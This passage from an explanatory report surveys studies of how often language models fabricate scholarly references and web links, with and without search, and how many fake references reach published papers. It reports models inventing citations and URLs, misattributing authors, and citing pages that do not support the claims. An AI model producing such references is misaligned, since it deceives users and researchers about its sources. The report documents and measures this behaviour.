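| GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini (newer) | 45.3% to 11.4% | 16.7% to 9.3% | 27% to 63% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 (newer) | 48.8% to 56.8% | 19.2% to 22.8% | 32% to 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout to Maverick (larger) | 49.4% to 33.5% | 18.0% to 11.8% | 27% to 19% |
| GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini (larger) | 23.3% to 11.4% | 17.8% to 9.3% | – to 63% |

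The choice of cut-off does not change the direction of any comparison, but it greatly changes the size of the difference. OpenAI's improvement shrinks from 34 percentage points at a cut-off of 80 to 7 at 65, because 63% of the GPT-4o-mini references that failed at 80 passed at 65, compared with only 18% of GPT-5-mini's. Nearly all the references Naser validated with scores between the two cut-offs were real. GPT-5-mini failed less often, but its failures were worse, with 37% only loosely resembling any real work, compared with 1% to 3% for nearly all the models from other developers.

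Even the 7-point improvement may not come from better memory. GPT-5-mini gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini, so papers from the supplied lists probably make up a much larger share of its total. This makes the upper limit on its failure rate from memory much higher, and the published totals cannot show which model was more accurate from memory. The table has no upper limit for GPT-5-nano because its failures outnumber the references left after subtracting the lists.

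The increase for Claude Haiku is smaller but harder to explain away, since both versions gave thousands of references beyond the lists. Naser suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the newer model for caution that does not carry over to explicit requests for references, that its training data may have contained fewer academic records, or that nobody tested citation accuracy during development. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations. Haiku 4.5 did cite less famous works, on which models tend to make more mistakes. Its confirmed references had a median of 362 citations, compared with 743 for Haiku 3.5.

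Larger models did better in both of Naser's size comparisons, and Topaz and colleagues found the same pattern. They could verify 13.1% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.6% of those from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Alibaba's Qwen3, the share rose from 0.9% for a version with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 12.9% for one with 235 billion. Size may not be the only cause, since a developer may also train its larger models on different data or tune them differently.

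Size matters so much that a new small model can fabricate more than an old large one, so an average for "new models" depends on which sizes it includes. In the biomedical audit, the five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their answers, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models. This improvement may come partly from a different mix of sizes, as well as from newer training.

### Comparisons across several versions

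In the same audit, Topaz and colleagues could verify 47.1% of GPT-4o's answers and 75.8% of those from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two years later. Among verifiable references, GPT-5.5 got the author list right 68.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% for GPT-4o.

Some progress does not show up in the fabrication rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the later Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost equal shares of verifiable references, 76.6% and 77.6%, but only 19.9% of Sonnet's answers were correct in every field, compared with 54.6% of Opus's. Sonnet usually gave the right first author and invented the others. Sonnet and Opus are different Anthropic model lines, so this comparison combines the effects of version and size. All these comparisons are approximate because the number of answers and the range of passages also varied between models.

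Newer models have not always fabricated fewer citations than their predecessors. In the legal audit by Liu and colleagues, the fabrication rate fell sharply from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then rose with GPT-5.1. Testing only the oldest and newest models would have shown a large improvement and missed the increase.

Results can also change from day to day. Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, tested ChatGPT-4.0 and 4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro, then tested the newer model of each pair with web search as well. They used 25 ear, nose and throat topics with well-known clinical guidelines and repeated every request on three consecutive days, collecting 1,947 references.

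Newer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini generally did better, but not consistently. Depending on the version and the day, 17% to 57% of ChatGPT's references were accurate, as were 10% to 42% of Gemini's. Entirely false references made up 1% to 22% of ChatGPT's and 0% to 26% of Gemini's. These ranges include versions with search, so the lowest rates of false references are not evidence that the models can recall references accurately without it.

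Agreement between the three days was weak, ranging from 0.01 to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each topic came from one highly cited guideline. ChatGPT gave that guideline on all three days for only 8% to 20% of topics, depending on the version, and Gemini did so for 4% to 16%. Researchers who ask each question only once may therefore mistake ordinary variation for a difference between versions, especially with so few topics.

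### Reasoning effort in GPT-5.5

A model's accuracy also depends on its reasoning effort. Mobini and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 1,000 papers from 1999 to 2021, giving it each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract but no access to search. They requested 20 references per paper at both the low and high settings. The model gave 39,986 of the 40,000 references, with the shortfall coming from one answer that stopped at six.

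A reference counted as verified if its title was at least 90% similar to the title in a database record, its author list was broadly similar and its first author had the same surname. A reference that met a looser standard counted as a possible match, and the rest counted as unresolved.

| Result | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Possible match | 9.3% | 8.5% |
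| Unresolved | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| No metadata error found | 61.5% | 71.7% |

The average gain in verified references was 6.5 percentage points per paper, with a 95% range of 5.8 to 7.3. Both settings covered the same papers and the number of references was fixed, so the gain cannot come from easier subjects or shorter lists.

The model may instead have chosen safer works. Mobini and colleagues acknowledge that the high-effort lists may contain more highly cited or better-indexed publications. Only 7,334 references, about 37% of each list, appeared in both lists for the same paper. Some of this difference would probably have occurred even if they had run the same setting twice.

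GPT-5.5 also returned a short summary of its reasoning with most answers. At high effort, the summaries more often included statements about uncertainty and checks of bibliographic details. Within each effort setting, however, lists whose summaries had more of these statements did not consistently contain more verified references. Harder papers may prompt both more caution and more mistakes, which could hide a benefit of caution, but a description of careful checking is still not evidence that the references exist.

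The 1,000 papers come from the collection that Algaba and colleagues used to test GPT-4o, so the two studies offer another rough comparison between generations. About 48% of GPT-4o's references were real, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.5 even at low effort. The studies used different databases and matching rules and requested different numbers of references, but the 30-point difference is large and is consistent with the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 in the biomedical audit.

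### What an unresolved reference may be

The unresolved rate for GPT-5.5 can include real articles cited with the wrong authors as well as invented ones, so it is not a fabrication rate. For nearly all the unresolved references, the software found database records, but none was similar enough to count as a match. Mobini and colleagues did not test the software on references known to be real, so there is no direct estimate of how many of those it would have left unresolved.

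Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did include such a control in *Citing Less Critically*. They removed 132,913 citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps with the same number of works. They looked up both the models' references and the original ones in Dimensions, a commercial database of research publications. The share of models' references with a match ranged from 39.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 81.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2. But 13.3% of the original references, which people had chosen, also had no match. That is about twice the unresolved rate for GPT-5.5 at high effort, although the studies used different databases and rules.

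The share of unmatched references that are fabricated also depends on the model. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined 100 unmatched titles from each model and classed 28% of GPT-5.1's and 73% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's as fabricated. In their smaller hand check, Zhao and colleagues found that just under half of the unmatched references were fabricated.

These percentages allow rough estimates for GPT-5.5. If 28% of its unresolved references were fabricated, fabrications would make up about 3% of all its references at low effort and 2% at high effort. If 73% were, the figures would be about 9% and 5%. Any fabrications among the possible matches would add to these totals. The decline is probably real, but its size depends on the share of unresolved references that are fabricated, which nobody has measured for GPT-5.5 and which may change with reasoning effort.

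### The models of late 2026

No published audit seems to have tested scholarly references from the GPT-6 models, the Claude 5 models or Gemini 4 without search access. The newest models tested this way appear to be GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from the first half of 2026. Their successors probably fabricate less, but this isn't certain, since the fabrication rate in the legal audit rose between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

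There is one related measurement, from Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions based on Thai court decisions. In one part, the models answered from memory, and the researchers looked up every statute section the models cited.

| Model | Sections cited | Sections that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6,157 | 0 |
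| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4,940 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3,692 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3,995 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 4,489 | 4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2% of the sections they cited. Some small open models invented far more, up to 53.0% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, so a recent model is not necessarily accurate.

These rates are much lower than any for scholarly references, but the task is easier. A legal code numbers its sections in sequence, so a guessed section of a well-known code often exists, whereas a made-up article title almost never matches a real article. Most of the invented citations (16,209 of 19,815) named a law that is not in the statute book. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also left out citations they could not check against their database, such as those to ministerial regulations it did not hold, and models may be less accurate on these obscure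 instruments.

The researchers compared the sections each model cited with those the court had relied on, using an F1 score from 0 to 1. When citing from memory, nearly all the commercial models scored between 0.26 and 0.60. The strongest models almost never cited a Thai statute section that did not exist, but they often cited sections the court had not used or missed ones it had. How often they invent an article on Thai law is unknown.

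### Better recall, shorter lists or more refusals

A model's fabrication rate can fall because it recalls more works, because it lists only the few it recalls best, or because it declines to answer. A user who needs 20 references benefits most from better recall. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 is consistent with better recall, since it gave more than three times as many real references on the same topics. GPT-5.5's improvement at high effort cannot come from shorter lists or refusals, but it may come partly from citing more famous works.

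Shorter lists are a more plausible explanation for GPT-5-mini. If nearly all the papers from Naser's lists are in its total, it gave fewer than one reference per request from memory. Naser's prompt asked for at least eight papers but only ones the model was confident existed, so a model confident of fewer than eight had to break one of these instructions. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained the GPT-5 models to cite only when their confidence is high. If so, the references they gave from memory should have been unusually accurate, but the published totals are not enough to confirm that.

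Older models sometimes warned that their references might not be real. One of the GPT-3.5 reviews that Walters and Wilder collected in 2023 included a note that its bibliography entries were samples, not actual sources. Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 20 influential articles on each of 25 psychology topics, and both models sometimes gave such warnings. The researchers left references with warnings out of their main results. Under that rule, a model's measured fabrication rate can fall because it warns more often, even if it recalls no more works.

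Refusals lower the fabrication rate among a model's answers only if the model declines the right requests. Suppose a model would answer 100 requests with 80 real references and 20 fabricated ones. If it declines half of the requests at random, it fabricates about 10 references instead of 20, but the rate among its answers is still about 20%. If the 50 requests it declines include all 20 that would have led to fabrications, the rate falls to zero. The rate among answered requests therefore shows whether the model is declining the requests it would have answered with fabrications.

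Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest real example of a newer model that fabricates less but also gives fewer real references. It declined about half of the biomedical requests, so at most 37.7% of its responses named a real work. Topaz and colleagues could verify 77.6% of the responses from the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which rarely declined. Their other figures imply that Opus 4.6 fabricated references in 13.0% to 22.4% of its responses, compared with 10.2% for Opus 4.8. For every 100 requests, the newer model gave 3 to 12 fewer fabricated references and about 40 fewer real ones.

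Among the requests it answered, Opus 4.8 had a fabrication rate of 21.3%, near the top of the range for Opus 4.6, so there is little sign that it mainly refused requests where it would have fabricated. Opus 4.8 fabricated less mainly because it answered fewer requests, though a user may still prefer a refusal to a false reference.

A newer model may recall papers better because it retains more from the same text or because its training data extends later, and Topaz and colleagues note that their audit cannot separate the two causes. *Priced Guidance* (2026), a study of whether models can generate future research ideas, shows how sharply recall can depend on a paper's date. It gave Claude Opus 5 only the titles of 849 prominent AI papers and had it describe what each paper did and found. Another model scored the descriptions from 0 to 100. The monthly average fell from 87.9 for papers from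 November 2025 to 52.6 for those from December, presumably because the training data contained little after that point.

A request for recent work therefore favours the newer model even if its memory is no better. This is less of a problem when comparing GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 on papers from 1999 to 2021, because those papers were published before either model's training ended. However, GPT-5.5's training data probably includes more papers that cite this older work, which would give the model more chances to memorise it.

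## What search and retrieval tools change

A model that can search can cite a paper it has not memorised, so search should help most with the obscure and recent works that models recall worst. Some search-equipped systems almost never fabricate references, but others still do so often. Much depends on how the system transfers a source from the search results into its answer.

### From search results to a citation

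When a user asks for sources, a search-equipped model writes a query. The surrounding software sends it to a search engine or database and adds the results, usually titles, URLs and short extracts, to the model's input. The model may then open some of the pages or write more queries before it writes an answer with citations. A deep research agent repeats this cycle many times, often with several models sharing the work, and produces a long report.

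A model that has a search tool may not use it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch asked three models for particular papers' details in BibTeX, a standard format for storing references. GPT-5 answered 12% of the requests about famous papers without using its search tool.

Even after a search, the model usually has to write the reference piece by piece, as it does from memory. If the results lack a page number or a co-author's first name, it can fill the gap with a likely one. It can also write a plausible web address for a page it never opened, because many sites build their addresses from a date and a title.

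Developers can prevent a model from inventing web addresses by letting it cite only pages it has visited. WebGPT, an early OpenAI research system, worked this way. Commercial systems might not, and their developers rarely explain how the systems turn search results into links.

### Links that never existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch measured how often these systems cite web pages that never existed. They tested every link in ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. A link failed if the site returned an error or did not respond. They then searched for each failed link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive held a copy from any date, they classed the link as stale, meaning that a real page had gone offline. Otherwise, they classed it as hallucinated.

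| System | Type | Links | Failed, archived copy exists | Failed, no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simple search | 641 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Simple search | 1,735 | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Deep research | 4,121 | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simple search | 2,433 | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Simple search | 1,609 | 1.1% | 4.8% |
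| GPT-4.1 | Simple search | 336 | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Simple search | 296 | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Simple search | 402 | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | Simple search | 387 | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | Deep research | 11,309 | 5.2% | 13.3% |

The abstract gives a total of 53,090 links for the ten systems, but the figures in the table add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the original dataset. The researchers excluded 13 of these, three of them because every link was hallucinated, which suggested that those systems had not really searched. The range of 3% to 13% therefore describes only the ten systems they kept.

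The two deep research agents had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. The higher rate came from Gemini, which supplied 73% of the deep research links. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose from 4.8% in simple search to 13.3% in deep research. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than any of the company's four simpler systems. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not check this from outside.

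The number of hallucinated links in a report also depends on how many links it contains. Gemini's agent averaged 113 links per report, so a typical report contained about 15 that the test classed as hallucinated. OpenAI's agent averaged 41 links, with one or two classed as hallucinated.

### Whether the archive test gives a lower bound

Rao and colleagues' test can err in both directions, although they describe their rates as conservative lower bounds. If a real page goes offline before the Wayback Machine copies it, the test classes its link as hallucinated, which inflates the rate. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote but list it among the reasons their rates are too low.

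Other errors lower the rate. Some sites respond to any address with a working page, such as their home page, so an invented address passes. The researchers also did not count links that returned a "forbidden" error, which many academic publishers send to automated visitors. When they opened 383 such links from a second dataset in a real browser, all but one led to a working site, but 84% showed only a paywall or a block page. A block page is evidence that the site exists, but much weaker evidence that the article does.

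Nobody has measured the relative size of these errors, so the rates are better read as estimates than as minimums. The evidence that the four simpler OpenAI systems fabricated links is fairly strong. About 109 of their links failed, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If many had been real pages, the archive would probably have held at least a few. The researchers extracted the links with a search pattern, so faulty extraction could still account for some of the failures, as it did for some of İlter's phantom citations.

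### Differences between fields

The second dataset contains 168,021 links from three models' answers to experts' questions in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2% of the links failed, and the failure rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The rate in medicine was also high, at 10.8%, mainly because of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In medicine, 17.4% of that model's links failed, compared with 4.0% of its links in mathematics and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links in medicine.

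These rates include real pages that have gone offline, so they don't measure fabrication. The researchers also took the links from the search tools' results rather than from the citations in the answers, and a model has little chance to invent an address in a list that a search engine supplies. The differences between fields therefore mostly show how often search results lead to pages that have moved or disappeared. Medical organisations, for example, often reorganise their websites.

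GPT-5.1's failure rate also depends on how its Reddit links are counted. Nearly a fifth of its links led to Reddit, which blocks large numbers of automated checks, so the researchers opened some by hand and then counted all the Reddit links as working. Excluding them raises the failure rate from 8.5% to 10.4%.

### Models that check their own links

A model can also test its links before answering. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program called urlhealth that reports whether a link works and, if the page is missing, whether the archive has a copy. They gave it to the same three models for 435 of the questions. The share of failed links dropped from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

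The true rates are probably somewhat higher. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because sites blocked it or limited its requests. In a sample of such links from the earlier test, 11% were dead. If the same share of these links is dead, another 1% to 2% of all the links do not work. The paper also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably hallucinated, which does not fit a failure rate of 0.6%. That list may include links the model proposed and later dropped.

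Weaker models benefit less. GPT-5-nano ran the program but kept proposing links it had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still failed.

### Chatbots compared with PubMed

In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, Ettien and colleagues tested what an ordinary user would get from six chatbots. Health sciences librarians asked the chatbots for articles on low-bacteria diets and on "teach-back", in which patients explain instructions in their own words before leaving hospital. They then asked for more articles three times, or twice with OpenEvidence, whose free version allowed no more.

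The paper came out in October 2026, but the librarians ran the tests in August and September 2024, mostly on free versions. The table shows the number of fabricated references in each response on the first topic, then the overall rates for both topics.

| Tool | First response | Second | Third | Fourth | Both topics | Both topics, each reference counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20 of 23 | 19 of 25 | 22 of 28 | 21 of 25 | 71% | 81% |
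| Gemini | 3 of 19 | 14 of 29 | 20 of 27 | 20 of 29 | 63% | 72% |
| Copilot | 0 of 30 | 18 of 35 | 11 of 25 | 15 of 30 | 42% | 73% |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 18 | 8 of 16 | 7 of 18 | 27% | 40% |
| Perplexity | 0 of 33 | 2 of 55 | 0 of 37 | 1 of 39 | 3% | 7% |
| OpenEvidence | 0 of 15 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 30 | – | 0% | 0% |

Copilot and Gemini did well at first but much worse when the librarians asked for more. The tools may have used search results for the first request and answered later ones without searching, but the counts alone are not enough to confirm this because they do not include which responses involved a search.

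The librarians also ran simple searches on PubMed. All the articles it returned were real, and anyone who repeats the search with the same date limit should get the same list. But only about three in ten of the articles were relevant, compared with all of OpenEvidence's. The chatbots mostly gave different librarians different articles, which makes them a poor basis for a systematic review.

A system that searches a fixed collection of papers can draw its references from works known to exist. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes a system that searches a very large collection of scientific literature before a model writes the answer. GPT-4o on its own often gave inaccurate or non-existent citations, and adding the search system improved the correctness of its answers by 12%. Experts compared the models' answers with 108 written by other experts, and preferred GPT-4o's answers 70% of the time with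 OpenScholar and 31% without it. They preferred the answers of a much smaller model with the same kind of search 51% of the time. The experts judged whole answers, including how much of the subject they covered, so these preferences do not measure how much fabrication fell.

### Errors in copying a reference

A model can find the right paper and still cite it inaccurately. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with 931 real papers from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and usually its first author, switched search on, and asked for a BibTeX entry. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every detail.

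Most errors were omissions. About 10% of details were missing and 1.8% were invented. Only 14 of the 2,793 entries had three or more details from a different paper, so the models rarely returned the record for the wrong paper.

The models got 92.7% of citation details right for famous papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93% for famous papers to 41% for recent ones. The models had searched for nearly all the recent papers. Gemini got 83% of the details right for these papers, compared with 57% for GPT-5 and 55% for Claude, so the quality of the search tool may matter a great deal.

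The researchers conclude that models often find the right paper and then rebuild its details from memory. That would explain why famous papers did best, but another possible reason is that search engines have fuller records of them than of papers only a few weeks old. The researchers acknowledge that the search tools do not show whether a model copied a detail or recalled it.

*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) separates finding a record from writing it out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers and had to produce a full entry for each.

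| Method | Entries correct in every detail |
|---|---|
| Web search only | 28.2% |
| Search in the DBLP database, model writes the entry | 47.1% |
| Search in DBLP, software copies the entry | 82.7% |

The second and third methods used the same database, so the 36-percentage-point gap comes almost entirely from having the model write the entry. The model mostly left details out and added no false ones. False details appeared only with web search, in 6.7% of entries. In one, the model changed the unfamiliar name "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad".

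Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar benefit from fetching a publisher's record automatically and asking the model to correct its entry using that record. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the model introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details it had got right. When GPT-5 and Claude had to search, fetch the record and write the entry in a single step, that figure was 4.8%. The researchers had used the same lookup service to build much of their answer key, which could favour this method. However, the gains were larger in the three fields where they had also consulted other databases.

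### Why a large test found no benefit from search

In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the average failure rate was 54.8% with search on and 52.7% without it. For nine of the models, the rate changed by less than one percentage point. ERNIE's rate fell by 8 points with search on, while GPT-5's rose by 16, to 59.0%. The rate for ByteDance's UI-TARS rose by 19 points, but its overall figures imply that it gave only about 1,700 usable references with search on, out of 14,400 requested.

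It would be surprising for so many models to fail at almost exactly the same rate if they had really searched. More likely, the search setting often had no effect, which fits the researchers' caveat about OpenRouter, the third-party service they used. Rao and Callison-Burch connected to each developer directly because shared interfaces did not support the search features they needed, and they confirmed that a search took place for 97.4% of entries.

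Xu and colleagues also switched on search together with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. The increase for GPT-5 could therefore come from either change or from their interaction. The results show that a setting labelled "search" may do little, but they are weak evidence about what a working search tool can achieve.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

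When retrieval works well, the remaining errors mostly concern what the source contains. SourceCheckup, a medical audit that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, examined both whether links were valid and whether sources supported the answers. Rao and colleagues report that in this audit, only 40% to 70% of links were valid when models had no web access, but models with retrieval did not invent any. Yet according to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, valid links did not ensure that the sources fully supported the answers, even with retrieval. The commercial legal research tools had the same weakness.

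In a newer test covering a wider range of subjects, *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a research agent and ran it with 14 models on 130 questions. For every citation, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific claim. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
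|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |

Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed to open, so invented URLs must be very rare in its reports. But fewer than half of its citations passed the third check. Some newer models scored lower than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

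The third column probably makes the models look worse than they are. Another language model judged the citations and failed any whose page contradicted the claim, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain. For the topic check, the software cut each page to 5,000 characters. If it did the same for the third check, it would have removed any supporting passage further down. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation may not have been meant to cover.

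Allowing more searches made the citations less reliable. With a limit of two searches or other tool uses, the cited page supported the claim for 79% of GPT-5.4's citations and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, the shares fell to 17% and 58%, although nearly all the links still opened and led to pages on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. Another possible explanation is that longer reports contain more specific claims, which are harder to support. The samples may also be small, since Claude's percentages at a limit of ten are consistent with as few as 39 citations.

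Small models make unsupported claims even when searching a limited collection of research papers. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), about 42% of the cited claims from a 4-billion-parameter model lacked support under the best conditions.

Some of these mismatches arise because a model writes a claim from memory and then looks for a page to cite for it. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of the citations in retrieval-based answers appeared to have been added this way. A page found this way may still support the claim.

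Other mismatches arise as information passes between the models in a deep research agent. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) followed individual sentences through three open-source systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one model summarises search results, another turns the summaries into notes, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. For each sentence, the researchers checked whether the model's input supported it and whether the model had kept the citations.

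Models that worked from one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences or extracts checked. The figure was 62% when AI-Q summarised all the results of a search together, and 71% in the notes. Many of these mistakes never reached the final report. Of those that did, 84.7% arose in the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements its material did not support, and the rest were faults such as missing or incomplete citations. The checking was also done by a language model, which agreed with human reviewers on 38 of 50 sentences.

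Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and gave it extracts from the original sources instead of another model's notes. The share of claims supported by their cited sources rose by 5 percentage points, and the quality of the reports did not fall.

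## How many fabricated references reach the published literature

Three analyses from April and May 2026 estimate how many fabricated references get past authors, reviewers and editors. Two cover the same archive of biomedical articles, but their rates differ by a factor of about 20.

### Counting the rise in unmatched references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They measured how much the share of unmatched references had risen since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not determine which individual references were fabricated.

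The software looked up each title in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources and corrected badly parsed titles, leaving 1.54% unmatched. The last step was a search on Google Scholar.

Some of the references that remain are real works that the databases lack. Their share was fairly stable before ChatGPT, so Zhao and colleagues treat it as background. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 references had no match in November 2022 and 37 in 10,000 had none in August 2025. The excess is 27 in 10,000, or 0.27%. A regression makes this comparison for every month while allowing for differences between the cited journals:

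unmatched rate = usual rate for the cited journal + excess for that month

Without the journal term, the excess would rise if authors cited more journals that databases cover poorly. The estimated number of fabrications is the excess multiplied by the month's total number of references.

| Collection | Papers checked | References | Excess, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references, August 2025 |
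|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals), 10% sample | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The first three collections hold preprints, and PubMed Central holds mostly published journal articles. The data end in August 2025, so the researchers fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts and projected the rest of the year, which gave a total of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025. The August counts for the four collections total 12,738. If the projected count for each of the last four months is at least that high, more than a third of the annual total is a forecast.

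### What could bias the estimate

The method assumes that the background rate would have stayed at its 2022 level without language models. It would therefore count some real references as fabricated if anything else has made them harder to match since then. For example, a paper from August 2025 may cite work from that summer that the databases had not yet indexed, but they have had years to index the works cited in 2022. Changes in how publishers format reference lists could have a similar effect.

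Such changes are unlikely to explain most of the rise. Each collection supplies its references in a different format, yet the unmatched rate climbed in all four at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues also had eight students search by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. In every collection, the share the students judged fabricated agreed with the regression's prediction within the margin of error. Because that margin is about 10 percentage points either way, the check rules out a large bias but not a moderate one.

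Several of the researchers' rules lower the estimate. A title counts as real if it begins or ends with a real title of at least ten characters. "Deep learning" is the full title of a famous 2015 paper, so an invented title such as "Deep learning for predicting bridge failure" could pass if the search returned that paper among its 20 closest candidates. For PubMed Central, the researchers also dropped references to journals that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, to avoid mistaking translated titles for fabrications, but this rule also removes references to invented journals. They call their total a probable lower bound, which is reasonable given how lenient the matching is, although slow indexing would raise the estimate.

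### Checking references by their PubMed numbers

*Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), flagged individual references. It covers 2,471,758 papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 and is separate from Topaz's audit of 26 models.

Of 125.6 million references, the researchers kept the 97.1 million that had a PMID. Their software compared each reference with the PubMed record for its PMID. When the two disagreed, a filter removed parsing errors, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, removed harmless variants such as shortened titles. The software then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of these, and as real but with the wrong PMID if it appeared in any.

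This process identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (The Retraction Watch article on the letter gives 4,406, apparently with two digits swapped.) Three reviewers checked 500 entries and put the precision at 91%. The researchers did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed.

The letter reports both the share of papers affected and the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which are easy to confuse.

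| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Affected papers per 10,000 | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | About 4 |
| 2025, whole year | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | – |
| 2025, last quarter | – | – | 51.3 |
| 2026, first seven weeks | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

Between 2023 and early 2026, the share of papers containing fabricated references rose about tenfold, and the number of fabricated references rose about fourteenfold. The widely quoted twelvefold increase is the rise in the number of fabricated references up to the end of 2025.

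The true increase may be steeper than twelvefold. At 91% precision, about 364 of the 4,046 references are false alarms, or 1.5 per 10,000 papers. If that rate was constant throughout, false alarms make up more than a third of the 2023 figure but only 3% of the late 2025 figure. Subtracting them raises the increase to roughly twentyfold.

### Checking the most suspicious papers

The third estimate comes from the Nature feature by Naddaf and Quill. Nature's news team worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software to publishers, on a random sample of just over 4,000 publications from 2025. The sample included journal articles, book chapters and conference papers, with equal numbers each month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley.

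Grounded AI's software gave each publication a risk score based on how many serious reference faults it had and how closely those faults resembled the ones in 20,000 papers the company had generated with two AI models. The journalists then checked the 100 publications with the highest scores. They confirmed that 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were genuine, and the other 13 publications were unclear.

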